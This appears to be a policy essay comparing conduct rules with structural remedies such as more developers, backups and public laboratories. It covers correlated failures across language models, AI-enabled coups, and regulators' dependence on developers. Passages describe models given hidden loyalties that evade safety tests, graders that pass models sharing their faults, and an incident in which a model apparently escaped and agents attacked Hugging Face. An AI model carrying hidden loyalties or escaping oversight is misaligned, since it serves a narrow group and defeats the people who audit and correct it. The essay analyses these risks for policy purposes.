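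*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have produced 13 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

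Faults shared between AI models could weaken the safety tests themselves. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A developer that relies on AI to grade its tests might therefore pass a model whose faults the grader shares.

However, random guessing may be the wrong comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and 80 per cent of the models that get it wrong choose one of them, while 10 per cent choose each of the others. Two independent models that both err will agree with probability

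0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66,

which is higher than the 60 per cent average that Kim and colleagues found. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed similar data with a method that allows for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg was an author of both studies.

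The new method can also hide real similarities. It estimates how hard each question is from the models' mistakes, so a weakness that every model shares looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared unrelated, but similarities emerged as they added other companies' models. In a separate set of 451 mostly open models, they found two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built the models and how.

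Whether adding developers would help depends on why models fail together. If they fail because a task is hard, another company's model will probably fail too, but if they fail because their developers use similar data and methods, a developer that works differently could help.

Tieman and Markou (2026) provide some evidence for the second explanation in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how differently each pair of models wrote. They then measured each pair's shared errors on ten separate benchmarks, adjusting for how common each wrong answer was among the other 36 models. Agreement on errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible.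 After further adjustments, the relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was statistically clear on only four.

Results for newer models suggest that models from different companies are almost as likely to fail together as models from the same company. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a difficult set of questions and found an average error correlation of 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different companies. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two models always failed on the same questions.) In a larger test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2 per cent. This would almost never have happened if the models had failed independently. But 17 problems is a small number, and any mistakes in the answer key would have inflated it.

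The form of the question also affected how often all the models failed together. In a multiple-choice science test, Chen found no question that all 52 models got wrong. When he removed the answer choices from 79 of the questions, every model got the same 10 wrong. Shared failures may therefore be more common in products that write reports or software than multiple-choice tests suggest.

Adding developers would make failures more independent only if the new developers built their models differently. A breakup would be a poor way to do this, because both successors could start with copies of the same model. A new company with its own data and methods would help more, but it would also add a competitor to the race.

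Services from different suppliers can also fail at the same time. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages for more than an hour on 3 September 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, found no public evidence that a single cloud or network failure had caused them all. The outages may have been a coincidence, but a business that had planned to switch from one of these services to another would still have had no working backup.

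A wider conduct rule could require hospitals and banks to keep a tested backup, including a way to work without AI. Regulators could also test models together and publish how often they fail on the same tasks. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, has advised authorities on how to track banks' dependence on a few AI suppliers. A backup rule would help during an outage even if the number of developers stayed the same, but it would do less about errors that nobody noticed.

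Relying on one algorithm is not always worse, however. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent rankings would have left out only 0.3 per cent. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to this kind of concern by pointing out that a shared algorithm changes who gets hired but not how many people do. Officials may also find discrimination easier to detect in one algorithm than in many. This is a good answer for hiring but is less reassuring about software faults, because a single fault can stop any number of banks at once.

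### Control by a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, argues that a model could obey its owner perfectly, pass every safety test and help that owner seize power. Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help. If AI could do their work, that person would need far fewer supporters. The head of an AI project might also give a model a hidden loyalty that security tests failed to detect, or reserve the most capable models for a small group.

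*AI Behind Closed Doors* connects the danger to internal use, because a company could gain power through models that outsiders did not know existed. Staff might also lose some influence, since a threat to leave, like the one that helped bring back Sam Altman, would carry less weight at a company whose models did most of its research.

The usual definition of catastrophic risk covers little of this, but a wider conduct rule could forbid hidden loyalties, require outsiders to inspect how developers train models, and require records of what executives ask the most capable models to do. However, an inspector may not find a loyalty that a skilled developer has tried to hide, and if the people seeking power run the government, they may also control the inspectors.

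The structural remedy is to keep several developers independent, so that no group has a large lead over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Within a company, limiting any one group's voting power could help, although at Anthropic it might shift power from the founders to less patient investors.

The best reply is that this approach gives more groups the means to seize power. Suppose each developer's leaders have a 2 per cent chance of trying. With one developer, an attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, so the overall risk is

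0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6 per cent.

With five developers, the chance that at least one group tries is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If rivals stop all but 10 per cent of attempts, the overall risk falls to about 1 per cent. But if more than about 17 per cent of attempts succeed, five developers are more dangerous than one. Whether five are safer than one depends on whether AI is more useful for attack or defence, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

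The state can still use its power against a company, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. That power makes a takeover by a company less likely, but it does not protect against officials who abuse it. A joint public project could increase that danger by giving the best models to people who already command the police and army.

### Regulators who depend on developers

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency begins to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, such as when officials adopt a company's view because its staff understand the technology better, or avoid a dispute because they need its cooperation. Most of the evidence from AI policy shows that officials depend on companies in these ways. There is much less evidence on whether this dependence has changed their decisions.

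Arnold and Llerena write that developers know much more than governments about AI and its risks. The state laws they examined require incident reports to include little more than a date and a short summary, so officials may not learn how a model escaped or whether the company ignored earlier warnings. Some of these laws also restrict states from sharing what they learn about internal use, so an agency with few experts may be unable to give the information to someone who could interpret it.

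The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can control outside investigators' access. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to METR (2026), their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or the earlier incidents during training.

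The public learned much of what it knows about the attack from OpenAI and from people to whom OpenAI gave access. The investigators were not regulators, though nothing suggests that they softened their findings, and METR took no payment from OpenAI. Even a subpoena may not be enough to get the facts, since California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own auditors, so the auditors would depend financially on the companies they audit. Lawmakers could instead charge developers a fixed fee and have an agency appoint the auditors.

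Companies can also influence the rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later lobbied against SB 53, the law that California passed instead. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could protect OpenAI by raising its competitors' costs. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it warned California that early-stage companies often could not afford to comply.

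Kimura also said that the new protections might be necessary, and the two possibilities are compatible. The law's main duties currently apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups would avoid the cost unless California lowered the threshold. OpenAI's request is therefore weak evidence of capture, but it shows why officials need their own experts to judge whether an expensive precaution works, rather than relying on the company that proposed it.

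A wider conduct rule could give government experts a legal right to enter a developer's offices, question staff and test internal models. Britain's AI Security Institute already employs researchers who test frontier models, but even a well-staffed agency would need access to models that developers had not released.

Structural tools could reduce this dependence. With several independent developers, an agency could compare one company's claims with another's. Hugging Face's disclosure is a small example of an independent company exposing a problem elsewhere, although Hugging Face was a victim of the attack and not a competitor. A breakup might also leave each successor company with less money for lobbying, but the successors could still lobby together through a trade association.

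A public laboratory with its own chips and researchers would give officials more in-house expertise. But if it built frontier models, the government would be supervising its own project, which would create a new conflict of interest. Officials might hide an accident to protect the project's budget, or impose stricter rules on private competitors.

### Comparing the tools

In the table, E marks an entry that rests at least partly on evidence, and A marks one that rests on argument alone.

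| Risk | What a wider conduct rule could do | What a structural tool could do | New risk from the structural tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from internal use | Require monitoring of all internal tests. OpenAI estimates this would have given early warning of the July attack (E) | Move dangerous tests to an independent organisation with less reason to hurry (A) | Another copy of the model for thieves to steal (A) |
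| The same failure in many products | Require tested backups, including ways to work without AI (A) | Add developers that use different methods. More varied models share somewhat fewer errors (E) | More pressure to race (A) |
| Control by a few people | Forbid hidden loyalties and inspect how developers train models (A) | Keep several developers independent so that they can check one another (A) | More groups able to attempt to seize power (A) |
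| Regulators who depend on developers | Give officials a legal right to inspect. The July investigation shows the limits of voluntary access (E) | Build a public laboratory with its own experts and chips (A) | A government that supervises its own AI project (A) |
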